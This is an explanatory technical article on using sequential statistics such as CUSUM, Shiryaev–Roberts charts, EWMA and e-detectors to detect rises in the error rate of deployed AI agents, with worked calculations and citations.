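# Detecting Changes in the Performance of Deployed AI Agents with Sequential Statistics

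## What it means to watch a deployed agent for a change

An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, tools and ordinary software to carry out tasks such as booking a flight, settling a refund or fixing a bug. An agent that did well in tests before launch can still start failing more often months later, because a provider has updated the model, an engineer has edited the instructions, or new customers have arrived with harder requests. Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting such changes while results are still coming in. It aims to raise an alarm soon after a real change and rarely at any other time. These goals conflict, because an alarm sensitive enough to go off early will also go off by chance.

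The first change-detection methods monitored factory production lines. Walter Shewhart plotted measurements on a control chart and raised an alarm the first time one fell outside preset limits. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from past measurements as well, which catches smaller shifts. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) notes that both men wanted schemes that were easy to run; proofs that some of them are optimal came later.

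Yao Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models belong in the same tradition, which engineers call statistical process control. People query a deployed model repeatedly, and its earlier answers shape later prompts, so it makes sense to study the whole stream of interactions. Good performance at launch may not last, because prompts, users, retrieved documents and the model itself all shift. The operator then needs to know whether the system's behavior has changed, and statisticians already have a theory for detecting such changes. Xie's article, an invited discussion without experiments, makes a good case that the problem fits the theory but leaves open how well the alarms work on real agents.

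Practitioners agree that deployed AI systems need to be monitored for changes. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They list several problems that still lack settled methods, including detecting drift, setting baselines, and deciding which deviations should trigger action.

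### An agent's log as an error stream

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent as a model and its harness working together. The harness is the software that passes requests to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Changing the harness therefore changes the agent, even if the model stays the same, so monitoring has to cover the two together.

Each finished task leaves a transcript, which contains the messages, tool calls and intermediate results, and an outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. The two can differ, as when a transcript ends with a message that the flight is booked but the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader (a program, a person or another model) checks the transcript or the outcome and returns pass or fail. In time order, these results form an error stream such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, where 1 is a fail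 and 0 is a pass.

The stream is noisy even when nothing has changed, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. An agent with a steady error rate of 10% will make between one and nine errors in about 97% of 50-task batches. If its error rate doubles to 20%, about 44% of batches will still contain nine errors or fewer, so nobody can reliably spot the change by looking at one batch.

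Pass or fail is only one possible score. Xie argues that no score suits every task, so the operator must choose one. Her candidates include corrections by users, agreement between an answer and the documents retrieved for it, the calibration of the model's stated confidence, and the error rate within one group of users. The choice limits what an alarm can detect. If a refund agent passes whenever the money reaches the customer, its recorded errors will not increase when it starts paying customers who do not qualify. Some tasks also cost more to score. Unit tests can score code automatically, but conversations often need a model as judge, and the judge makes errors of its own.

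### What can move the error rate

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes that providers make after release by where they occur. Some alter the model's weights, through further training or through quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Many others leave the weights alone and alter the system around them:

- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request
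- the filters that block certain content
- the retrieval of documents and the model's access to tools
- the routing of requests between models
- the default budget of computation for each answer

An operator may not hear about any of this. Providers offer aliases, which are names that point to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" had pointed to several successive model versions since May 2024. All nine providers in their sample offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias stood for. Requesting a dated version removes only this source of change.

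In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often served models change. They sent a one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. Their test found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. The rate was about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the host Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. These figures count any lasting shift in the probabilities, including shifts caused by new hardware or serving software, so many of the changes may not have affected how often an agent fails.

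Prompts change often as well. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) counts twelve dated releases of the official Claude Sonnet system prompt, with an average of 1,319 words added or removed between releases. A small edit can do damage. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a pilot in which a team replaced a structured instruction with a free-form one. The quality of the agent's account-lookup step dropped, and the fault spread to later steps. The team reverted the edit within hours.

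A change in users' requests can also move the error rate, even if the agent stays the same. If an agent fails on 5% of simple requests and 30% of complex ones, its overall error rate is 10% when 80% of requests are simple and 20% when only 40% are. The error stream alone doesn't show whether the mix of requests changed or the agent became worse at everything.

A fixed bank of test tasks helps separate the two cases because it holds the inputs constant. If errors rise on the bank, the agent has changed. If they rise only in live traffic, the requests or the live environment are the likelier cause. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh set of shifted inputs. It also defines a drift statistic, the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. This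 statistic does not count a right answer that becomes a wrong one, since both are answers, so correctness needs its own score. A fixed bank also gives no warning about kinds of request that it does not contain.

### Change-point, alarm and delay

The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard vocabulary. In the simplest model, the results are independent and follow one distribution up to an unknown moment, the change-point, and another from then on. If an agent's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the first distribution has the 10% rate. This rate is the baseline, the level that counts as normal, and the operator estimates it before monitoring starts.

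Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt argue in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) that fixed baselines become useless for groups of interacting agents, because such agents drift naturally as they exchange messages.

A detector computes a statistic from the results so far and raises an alarm the first time the statistic passes a threshold. It is therefore a stopping rule, which means the decision to stop after task *n* may depend only on the first *n* results. An alarm before the change-point is a false alarm. Two averages describe how well the rule works.

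The average run length, or ARL, is the expected number of tasks until an alarm when nothing has changed. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. If an agent handles 500 tasks a day and its detector has an ARL of 10,000, the team should expect a false alarm every 20 days on average, though the first may come on day two.

Detection delay is the number of tasks, or the time, between a real change and the alarm. A delay of 100 tasks lasts under five hours at 500 tasks a day and five days at 20 tasks a day. In both cases, if the error rate has risen from 10% to 20%, the agent makes about ten extra errors before the alarm.

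The threshold controls both averages. Xie and Zou's survey illustrates this with simulated measurements whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, far too little to see on a plot. CUSUM, the running sum that grew out of Page's proposal, detected the shift after 60 observations with a threshold of 2. With a threshold of 1, it would have been faster but would also have given a false alarm at observation 112. How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. Yao Xie lists responses ranging from recalibration and human review to suspending a feature, and a team will tolerate far more unnecessary reviews than unnecessary suspensions.

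### How much evidence one result carries

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability after the change divided by its probability before. If the agent has a 10% chance of error before the change and a 20% chance after it, an error has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.10 = 2, and a success has a ratio of 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89.

If the results are independent, their ratios multiply. Three errors and seven successes give 2³ × (8/9)⁷ ≈ 3.5, so those ten results are about 3.5 times as probable at the higher error rate as at the baseline. One error and nine successes give about 0.69, which is mild evidence for the baseline.

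Statisticians usually take logarithms, which turn the products into sums. An error then adds 0.693 and a success subtracts 0.118, so roughly six successes cancel one error. The average per task after the change is

0.20 × 0.693 − 0.80 × 0.118 ≈ 0.044.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is positive whenever the two differ. Before the change, the average is negative, here about −0.037. A running total therefore tends to drift down before the agent deteriorates and up afterward, and detectors use that reversal. Every hundred tasks after the change add about 4.4 to the total on average, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of around 85 to 1.

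Small deteriorations are much harder to detect because the KL divergence between the old and new error rates is smaller. For a rise from 10% to 12% it is only 0.0021, so gathering as much evidence takes about 21 times as many tasks as for a rise from 10% to 20%. For a rise from 10% to 50% it is 0.51, and a handful of tasks is enough. These calculations assume that the operator knows both error rates, but the rate after a change is rarely known in advance.

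### Why repeating an ordinary 5% test fails

A team without a sequential method might run a significance test every week on the data so far and investigate whenever the p-value drops below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. That threshold keeps the probability of a false alarm at 5% only if the team tests once, on a sample whose size it fixed beforehand. Repeated testing raises that probability.

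Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, met the same habit in medicine. Of 40 investigators who answered a survey, 33 had already analyzed results while their trial was running, and most had no rule for when to stop. Pocock tabulated what happens when two treatments are equally good and someone repeats a 5% test on the accumulating data at equal intervals:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
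|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports closely matching results from 20,000 simulated trials of a reading app with no effect. When each trial stopped at the first p-value below 5%, 19.5% of trials gave a false positive within ten looks at the data and 37.6% within a hundred.

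The chance of a false alarm grows fairly slowly here because successive tests share most of their data. It grows faster for a team that tests only each week's new results. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% after five weeks, 40% after ten and 93% after a year.

Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter significance level at each look, 1.58% for five looks or 1.06% for ten, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. The organizers must choose the number of looks in advance. That suits a trial with an end date, but a deployed agent has no planned last look. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that with unlimited data, the false-positive rate of repeated testing at any fixed level can reach 100%. This is one reason to judge detectors by their ARL, which remains meaningful when monitoring has no end.

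Testing all results since launch has a second weakness, which stricter significance levels make worse. Recent failures barely change an error rate averaged over a much longer earlier record. For example, if an agent handles 10,000 tasks at a 10% error rate and then 100 tasks at 20%, its overall error rate rises only to 10.1%.

### Live alarms and completed records

Everything above concerns detection as data arrive. Offline, or retrospective, detection finds changes in a completed record. An offline method can use results from before and after a suspected change, so it usually gives a more accurate date for the change, but it cannot warn anyone in time.

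The two work well in sequence. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at task 1,300. For each earlier task, an analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of all results from that task onward. The task with the largest product is the best estimate of the change-point. If the estimate is task 1,210, the team can look up what it released around then. A prompt edit from the same afternoon would be a possible cause, but the timing alone would not prove it, especially if a provider also changed something that day. The team could test the edit's effect directly by running the old and new prompts on the same fixed bank of tasks.

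## The trade between false alarms and delay when the error rates are known

The strongest theorems on change detection cover a simplified case in which results are independent and the operator knows the error rates before and after the change (here 10% and 20%), but not when the change happens. The theorems give the shortest possible delay for a given ARL and identify the rules that achieve it.

### CUSUM on a 0/1 stream

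A plain running total of log likelihood ratios, which adds 0.693 for each error and subtracts 0.118 for each success, is a poor detector. While the agent is healthy, the total drifts down, reaching about −37 after 1,000 tasks. If the error rate then doubles, the total takes more than 800 tasks to get back to zero.

Page's solution was to restart the total at zero whenever it would turn negative. If *z*ₙ is the log likelihood ratio of task *n*, CUSUM is

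*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ), starting from *W*₀ = 0,

and the alarm comes the first time *W* reaches a threshold *h*. Restarting throws away old successes, which carry no information about a change that came after them. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that *W* also equals the largest total over all possible starting points. CUSUM therefore tracks the most likely change-point while storing only one number.

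Here are ten tasks worked by hand:

| Task | Result | Calculation | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0 − 0.118, restart | 0 |
| 2 | success | 0 − 0.118, restart | 0 |
| 3 | error | 0 + 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4 | success | 0.693 − 0.118 | 0.575 |
| 5 | success | 0.575 − 0.118 | 0.458 |
| 6 | error | 0.458 + 0.693 | 1.151 |
| 7 | success | 1.151 − 0.118 | 1.033 |
| 8 | error | 1.033 + 0.693 | 1.726 |
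| 9 | success | 1.726 − 0.118 | 1.608 |
| 10 | success | 1.608 − 0.118 | 1.490 |

The sums were calculated from unrounded scores, which affects their last digits. The sum was last zero after task 2, so if the agent has changed, task 3 is the most likely first task after the change. The final sum, 1.490, is the natural logarithm of 4.4, so the results of tasks 3 to 10 are 4.4 times as probable at a 20% error rate as at 10%. That is weak evidence, since a useful threshold for the sum in this stream is between 5 and 10.

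Hospitals have used this form of CUSUM for years. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) describes surgery as its first major field application. Steiner and colleagues used it to track whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had moved away from an acceptable baseline. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) implements a version that scores a patient as 1 if a bad outcome occurs within a set number of days, so each score arrives late, as some agents' scores do.

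### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic and a guaranteed ARL

CUSUM keeps only the best starting point. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them. Write *L*ₙ for the likelihood ratio of task *n*, which is 2 for an error and 8/9 for a success. Then

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) × *L*ₙ, starting from *R*₀ = 0,

and the alarm comes when *R* reaches a threshold *A*. The 1 allows for a change that begins with the current task. On the ten tasks above, *R* runs 0.89, 1.68, 5.36, 5.65, 5.91, 13.83, 13.18, 28.36, 26.09, 24.08.

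This statistic has a short proof that a threshold of *A* gives an ARL of at least *A*:

1. If nothing has changed, the average likelihood ratio is exactly 1, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.
2. Whatever has happened so far, the expected next value of *R* is therefore 1 plus its current value. *R* minus the number of tasks has no tendency to rise or fall, which makes it a martingale.
3. By Doob's optional stopping theorem, this balance still holds at the moment of the alarm. The expected value of *R* at the alarm equals the expected number of tasks until the alarm, which is the ARL.
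4. *R* is at least *A* at the alarm, so the ARL is at least *A*.

A threshold of 10,000 thus guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 tasks. The ARL is also below about 20,000, because only an error can push *R* over a threshold this high, and an error at most doubles 1 + *R*.

The proof also covers CUSUM. CUSUM uses the logarithm of the largest of the likelihood ratios that Shiryaev–Roberts adds together. Because these ratios are positive, the largest cannot exceed their sum, so CUSUM with a threshold of ln *A* never gives an alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of *A*. A CUSUM threshold of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 therefore guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000.

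Shiryaev started from a Bayesian version of the problem, in which each task has a small probability ρ of being the first after the change. The operator updates the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when it gets high enough. Veeravalli and Banerjee state the theorem that this rule has the shortest average delay among all rules whose probability of a false alarm stays within a set limit. With ρ = 0.001, the probability of a change by task 10 is about 1% before any results come in, and the three errors above raise it to about 2.4%. As ρ shrinks toward zero, a rescaled form of Shiryaev's statistic becomes *R*. Most operators have no good estimate of ρ, so the rest of the theory does not use one.

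### What counts as the worst delay

The delay depends on the statistic's value when the change occurs. A CUSUM at 4 will reach its threshold sooner than one at zero. No rule gives the shortest delay for every change-point at a given ARL, so statisticians compare rules by their worst case, which they define in two main ways.

Page's 1954 paper came before either definition. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) recounts that Page judged CUSUM by its average run length in two cases, when nothing changes and when the process is bad from the first observation.

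Gary Lorden proved the first optimality theorem for CUSUM in 1971. He measured delay under the least favorable change-point and the least favorable results before it. For CUSUM, the least favorable results are those that leave the sum at zero just before the change. Lorden showed that as the ARL grows, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest achievable worst-case delay approaches 1.

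Part of Lorden's argument shows why CUSUM works. It uses a test that reads results one at a time and, if nothing has changed, has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever giving a positive result. A new copy of the test starts at every task, and the scheme raises an alarm as soon as any copy turns positive. Lorden showed that the ARL of this scheme is at least 10,000 tasks and that its delay is no longer than the average time one copy takes to detect a change. When each copy is a likelihood-ratio test, the scheme is CUSUM.

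In 1986 George Moustakides proved that for any ARL, not only a very long one, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay in Lorden's sense, provided that its threshold gives that ARL exactly.

Moshe Pollak had proposed a milder definition in 1985, which averages the delay over all the histories that have not yet caused an alarm and takes the worst case only over the change-point. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) calls this criterion "less pessimistic". Pollak proved that if a Shiryaev–Roberts rule starts from a specially chosen random value, the gap between its worst delay and the smallest possible one shrinks to zero as the ARL grows.

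The two definitions give the same number for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules that start at zero. A change takes longest to detect when the statistic is at zero, and the statistic is always at zero when the change comes at the first task. The definitions differ for rules with a head start.

Moustakides later showed, in *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), that both definitions come from one general model of how the change-point arises. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain this with an adversary who picks the change-point to make the delay as long as possible. The resulting delay is Lorden's if the adversary can see the results and Pollak's otherwise. For a deployed agent, a provider that updates a model on its own schedule resembles an adversary who cannot see the results. A team that ships a new prompt only after a week with few errors comes closer to one who can, because CUSUM is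 likely to be at zero after such a week.

*Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) characterized the solution to Pollak's problem for finite ARLs, which had been open until then. The near-optimal rules update a statistic much like *R*, but the amount added at each task and the threshold can both vary over time. The usual Shiryaev–Roberts rules are therefore not always optimal. For example, if the error rate rises from 25% to 50% and the ARL is only 2, the best possible worst-case delay is 1.5 tasks, but none of the usual rules gets below 2.

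This has little practical effect on agent monitoring. Tajer's closed formula for 0/1 data covers ARLs only up to one divided by the baseline error rate, which is 10 tasks here. At that ARL, the best rule is to raise an alarm at the first error. In numerical tests on bell-curve data with an ARL of 10, the new rules beat the best classical Shiryaev–Roberts rule by at most about 2%, and Pollak's theorem implies that the possible gain shrinks as the ARL grows.

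The choice between the two classical statistics depends more on when the change is likely to come. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a comparison in which CUSUM had the shorter average delay for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts for late ones. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved that Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal for a distant change if the operator restarts it after each false alarm. Shiryaev–Roberts therefore suits an agent that runs for months between changes.

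### The delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL

After the change, the CUSUM total rises by the KL divergence per task on average. It has to climb from zero to a threshold of ln(ARL), so the delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(ARL) / KL divergence.

Lorden proved that no rule can beat this by more than a vanishing fraction as the ARL grows. The survey by Xie and colleagues credits Lai with extending the limit to Pollak's definition. For a 10% baseline, the formula gives:

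| Error rate after the change | KL divergence per task | Delay at an ARL of 10,000 | Delay at an ARL of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0122 | 753 tasks | 941 tasks |
| 20% | 0.0444 | 207 tasks | 259 tasks |
| 30% | 0.1537 | 60 tasks | 75 tasks |

Reducing false alarms from one every 10,000 tasks to one every 100,000 adds only 25% to the delay, because ln 100,000 is 1.25 times ln 10,000. For a team running 500 tasks a day, the added delay is 52 tasks, or about two and a half hours, and false alarms would come every 200 days instead of every 20.

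The KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the rise in the error rate, so halving a small rise roughly quadruples the delay. The formula gives a delay of about 4,400 tasks for a rise to 12% and about 17,000 for a rise to 11%.

### Exact values from a Markov chain

These approximations greatly overestimate the delay for an agent with a 10% baseline. The exact delay is easy to calculate, so nobody has to rely on them.

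Brook and Evans introduced the standard method in 1972. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) uses it for factory measurements, dividing the range between zero and the threshold into many small intervals and treating each one as a state of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one.

For 0/1 results, whole-number scores remove the need for intervals. The scores 0.693 and −0.118 have a ratio of about 5.9 to 1, so +6 for an error and −1 for a success are close substitutes. They are the exact proportions for a rise to 19.4%. Suppose that the alarm comes at 51. The sum can then stand at any whole number from 0 to 50. Let *T*(*s*) be the expected number of tasks until the alarm from a sum of *s*. At a 10% error rate,

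*T*(*s*) = 1 + 0.1 × *T*(*s* + 6) + 0.9 × *T*(*s* − 1),

where *T* is zero at 51 or above and a success at zero leaves the sum at zero. This gives 51 equations with 51 unknowns, which a computer solves at once. *T*(0) is the ARL. Solving again with 0.2 and 0.8 in place of 0.1 and 0.9 gives the worst-case delay.

The answers are an ARL of about 10,600 tasks and a delay of 113 tasks, little more than half of the 207 in the table. During those 113 tasks the agent makes about 11 more errors than it would have made at its old rate. Similar charts for the other two cases also have shorter delays than the formula predicts:

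| Error rate after the change | Scores for an error and a success | Alarm at | ARL | Exact delay | Delay from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +7, −1 | 77 | 9,960 | 307 | 753 |
| 20% | +6, −1 | 51 | 10,600 | 113 | 207 |
| 30% | +4, −1 | 23 | 10,600 | 40 | 60 |

The gap arises because a CUSUM threshold of ln(ARL) is far higher than it needs to be. On the whole-number scale, a threshold of ln 10,000 corresponds to an alarm at about 84. A chart with that threshold has a delay of around 195 tasks, close to the formula's figure, but its true ARL is around 400,000 rather than the intended 10,000. An operator who sets the threshold by the formula therefore gets far fewer false alarms than planned, but detects changes later than necessary.

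The formula predicts changes in the delay better than it predicts the delay itself. For a rise to 20%, a tenfold increase in the ARL adds about 52 tasks in both the formula and the exact calculation, though 52 is nearly half of 113. Halving the rise from ten percentage points to five multiplies the delay by 2.7 in the exact calculation and by 3.6 in the formula.

Some teams may prefer to limit the probability of any false alarm over a fixed period, such as a quarter. Baron and Malov (2025), in *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process*, derive fast exact recursions for CUSUM's moments and use them to set thresholds that limit this probability.

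### When the guess about the new error rate is wrong

In practice the operator has to guess the error rate after a change. A CUSUM tuned to 20% keeps the same two scores whatever the true rate is, so its average step is positive only if the true rate exceeds

0.118 / (0.693 + 0.118) ≈ 14.5%.

If the agent's error rate rises from 10% to 12%, the sum still drifts downward, and only an unlucky run of errors will set off the alarm. With the +6 and −1 scores and a threshold of 51, that takes about 1,750 tasks on average. Raising the threshold enough to make false alarms a tenth as frequent more than triples the wait.

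The same Markov-chain calculation shows how the three charts above perform when the guess is wrong. Each entry is the exact delay in tasks:

| True error rate after the change | Chart tuned to 15% | Chart tuned to 20% | Chart tuned to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 307 | 355 | 678 |
| 20% | 122 | 113 | 150 |
| 30% | 55 | 46 | 40 |

Overestimating the new error rate delays detection more than underestimating it. The chart tuned to 30% takes more than twice as long as the best chart to detect a rise to 15%, whereas the chart tuned to 15% needs only 9 more tasks than the best chart to detect a rise to 20%, and 15 more to detect a rise to 30%. A sensible default is therefore to tune the chart to the smallest deterioration worth acting on. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a general version of this idea, which designs the detector for the least favorable distribution in a range. This detector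 is as simple to run as ordinary CUSUM and can outperform more elaborate methods at moderate false-alarm rates.

An operator can also run several charts at once, each tuned to a different error rate, and respond to the first alarm. The charts' false alarm rates roughly add up, so three charts need an ARL of about 30,000 each to have a combined ARL of 10,000.

A mixture combines the charts into one statistic, such as the average of three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics tuned to error rates of 15%, 20% and 30%. The martingale proof also works for the average, so a threshold of 10,000 still guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000. If the true rate is 20%, the statistic tuned to 20% can set off the alarm alone once it reaches 30,000. Growing by the extra factor of three takes ln 3 / 0.044, or about 25 more tasks. Mixtures can also spread their weight over a continuous range of rates.

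The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) estimates the new error rate from the data. For every possible starting point, it takes the share of errors since then as the new rate and calculates the evidence for a change to that rate. Suppose the last 100 tasks contain 14 errors. A sum tuned to 20% gives −0.43, slight evidence against a change. The GLR compares 14% with 10% and gives +0.80, evidence for a change. Lorden proved that GLR-based CUSUM matches the first-order delay of a detector tuned to the true new rate, whatever that rate is.

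This flexibility makes the GLR harder to run, because it has no simple update from one task to the next and must be computed from the whole history. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, note that its memory and computing time grow at least in proportion to the number of observations. Looking back over a limited window prevents this growth, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown. Their e-detectors use mixtures partly to avoid such windows.

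A few charts or a small mixture is enough for most agents, because error rates have a narrow range and the table shows that a chart tuned a little too low performs well across much of it.

### Shewhart and EWMA charts

Many monitoring dashboards use simpler rules, such as the Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest observation or batch. Xie and colleagues note in their survey that, for a given false-alarm rate, this chart has the highest probability of detecting a change the moment it happens. It therefore suits large, sudden failures.

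A single 0/1 result can't support such a chart, because an alarm at every error would have an ARL of 10. The operator has to group tasks into batches. This table compares two batch rules with the CUSUM that uses scores of +6 and −1, assuming that the change coincides with the start of a batch:

| True error rate | Batches of 10, alarm at 5 errors | Batches of 50, alarm at 12 errors | CUSUM, alarm at 51 |
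|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 6,100 | 15,500 | 10,600 |
| 15% | 1,010 | 800 | 355 |
| 20% | 305 | 173 | 113 |
| 50% | 16 | 50 | 21 |

Each entry is the average number of tasks until an alarm, so the first row gives the ARLs. CUSUM detects small and moderate changes much faster than the batches do, even the small batches, which raise more false alarms. Small batches are faster only when the agent starts failing half the time, and then by five tasks. Lowering the CUSUM threshold to match their ARL cuts that lead to about three tasks. With large batches, no alarm can come until all 50 tasks are complete, however badly the agent is failing.

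An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a compromise between the latest result and the whole past. It updates a smoothed error rate with

new average = λ × latest result + (1 − λ) × old average,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A small λ gives a long memory, and λ = 1 turns the chart into a Shewhart chart. The alarm comes when the average passes a limit, often three of its own standard deviations above the baseline.

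With λ = 0.01 and a 10% baseline, this limit is 16.4%. The expected value of the average reaches it about 100 tasks after the error rate jumps to 20%, or 18 tasks after a jump to 50%. With λ = 0.05, the average reacts faster but is noisier, so the limit has to be higher, at 24.4%. The expected average then crosses the limit 9 tasks after a jump to 50%, but it never reaches the limit after a jump to 20%, so only chance fluctuations can set off the alarm. Textbooks commonly recommend values of λ from 0.05 to 0.25 for factory measurements, but these would be a poor choice for detecting a doubling of this agent's error rate.

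An alarm limit of three standard deviations also does not give one fixed ARL, particularly for lopsided 0/1 data, so an EWMA needs the same calibration as CUSUM. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) does this with a Markov chain that divides the safe range of the average into small intervals and adds a final state for the alarm. An EWMA's value is an error rate, which is easier to read on a dashboard than a sum of log likelihood ratios. A team can plot the EWMA and use CUSUM for the alarm.

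## Guarantees when the distributions are unknown

The theorems on CUSUM assume that tasks are independent and that the operator knows the error rates before and after the change. These assumptions rarely hold for deployed agents, because related requests arrive together, the old error rate is estimated from a limited sample, and the new one is unknown. Statisticians have since found detectors that keep a false-alarm guarantee under much weaker assumptions. Most of them track the winnings of a hypothetical gambler who bets that something is wrong, which are unlikely to grow large unless something is.

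### Betting against a limit on the error rate

Suppose an operator claims that the agent's chance of error on the next task is at most 10%, whatever happened on the tasks before it. A gambler who doubts this starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on every task. If *x* is 1 for an error and 0 for a success, each task multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(*x* − 0.10),

where λ is the size of the bet and lies between 0 and 10. With λ = 10/9, an error multiplies the wealth by 1 + (10/9) × 0.9 = 2 and a success by 1 − (10/9) × 0.1 = 8/9. These are exactly the likelihood ratios of the chart for a rise from 10% to 20%. A larger bet suits a larger rise: λ = 20/9 gives the ratios for a rise to 30%.

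If the true chance of error on the next task is *p*, the gambler's wealth changes on average by a factor of 1 + λ(*p* − 0.10), which is at most 1 whenever *p* is at most 10%. If the claim is true, the gambler therefore cannot expect to gain on any task, so the guarantee holds even if *p* varies and the tasks depend on one another.

The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-process, a nonnegative measure of evidence. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the gambler stops. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20 units. The expected final wealth under this plan is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This result, Ville's inequality, solves the problem of repeated looks. An operator who declares a change only when the wealth reaches 20 can check after every task, indefinitely, and the chance of ever getting a false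 positive is at most 5%.

The argument depends only on the average of *x*, so it also covers partial failures. A task that the agent half completes can score 0.5, which multiplies the wealth by 1.44. A likelihood ratio would require a model of how often each score occurs.

However, the claim is stricter than an average failure rate of 10%. If failures come in bursts, an agent may fail on 10% of tasks overall but on 40% of those that follow a failure. The claim is then false, and a false alarm can come sooner than the guarantee allows.

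### From one gambler to an e-detector

A gambler who starts betting at launch has lost nearly everything by the time a late change occurs. Shin and colleagues therefore add a new gambler with 1 unit at every task. Their Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector is the gamblers' total wealth, and their CUSUM e-detector is the wealth of the richest gambler. If every gambler bets λ = 10/9, these are the same Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM charts as before, but with a new guarantee.

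Shin and colleagues prove that an alarm threshold of 1/α gives an ARL of at least 1/α. Whether a gambler joins before the alarm depends only on earlier results. Given those results, the expected wealth at the alarm of a gambler who joins is at most the 1 unit they brought. The expected total at the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of gamblers, which equals the expected number of tasks, or the ARL. The total is at least 1/α when the alarm sounds, so the ARL is also at least 1/α. As with the classical charts, the result carries over to CUSUM.

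A bound on the delay needs an extra assumption, that the results after the change are independent of each other and of earlier results, and share one distribution. The worst-case delay of either e-detector is then at most

ln(1/α)/*D* + *V*/*D*² + 1,

where *D* and *V* are the mean and variance, after the change, of the logarithm of the factor by which a task multiplies the wealth. For a rise from 10% to 20% and an ARL of 10,000, this comes to 262 tasks. If the operator knows only that the new rate lies between 15% and 30%, a mixture of bets has a similar bound, which is about 364 tasks when the true rate is 20%.

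The actual delays are shorter. With a threshold of 10,000, the CUSUM version takes about 195 tasks and the Shiryaev–Roberts version about 130. A CUSUM with an exactly calibrated threshold took 113, but that calibration relied on independent tasks with a constant 10% error rate. In this example, the broader guarantee of the Shiryaev–Roberts version adds fewer than 20 tasks of delay. Shin and colleagues recommend this version when the operator cannot calibrate, because at the same threshold it never raises its alarm later than CUSUM.

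They also tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose form varied too much for a simple model. They used it to detect a rise in the average score difference from −1 or below to above +1, assuming only that no game ended with a margin of more than 80 points. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

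### When the baseline is unknown too

These e-detectors still need a limit, such as a 10% error rate, that separates normal behavior from a problem. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) removes this requirement. For each possible constant error rate, its detector calculates the evidence that the agent has not had that rate all along, adding it up over all starting times as Shiryaev–Roberts does. It then takes the smallest of these values, so an alarm means that no constant rate explains the record well.

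The ARL guarantee still holds because the smallest value never exceeds the value for the true rate, and the value for the true rate is a valid e-detector. The method detects falls in the error rate as well as rises. The main results assume independent observations, but an appendix gives a version for streams in which the chance of an error depends on whether the previous task failed.

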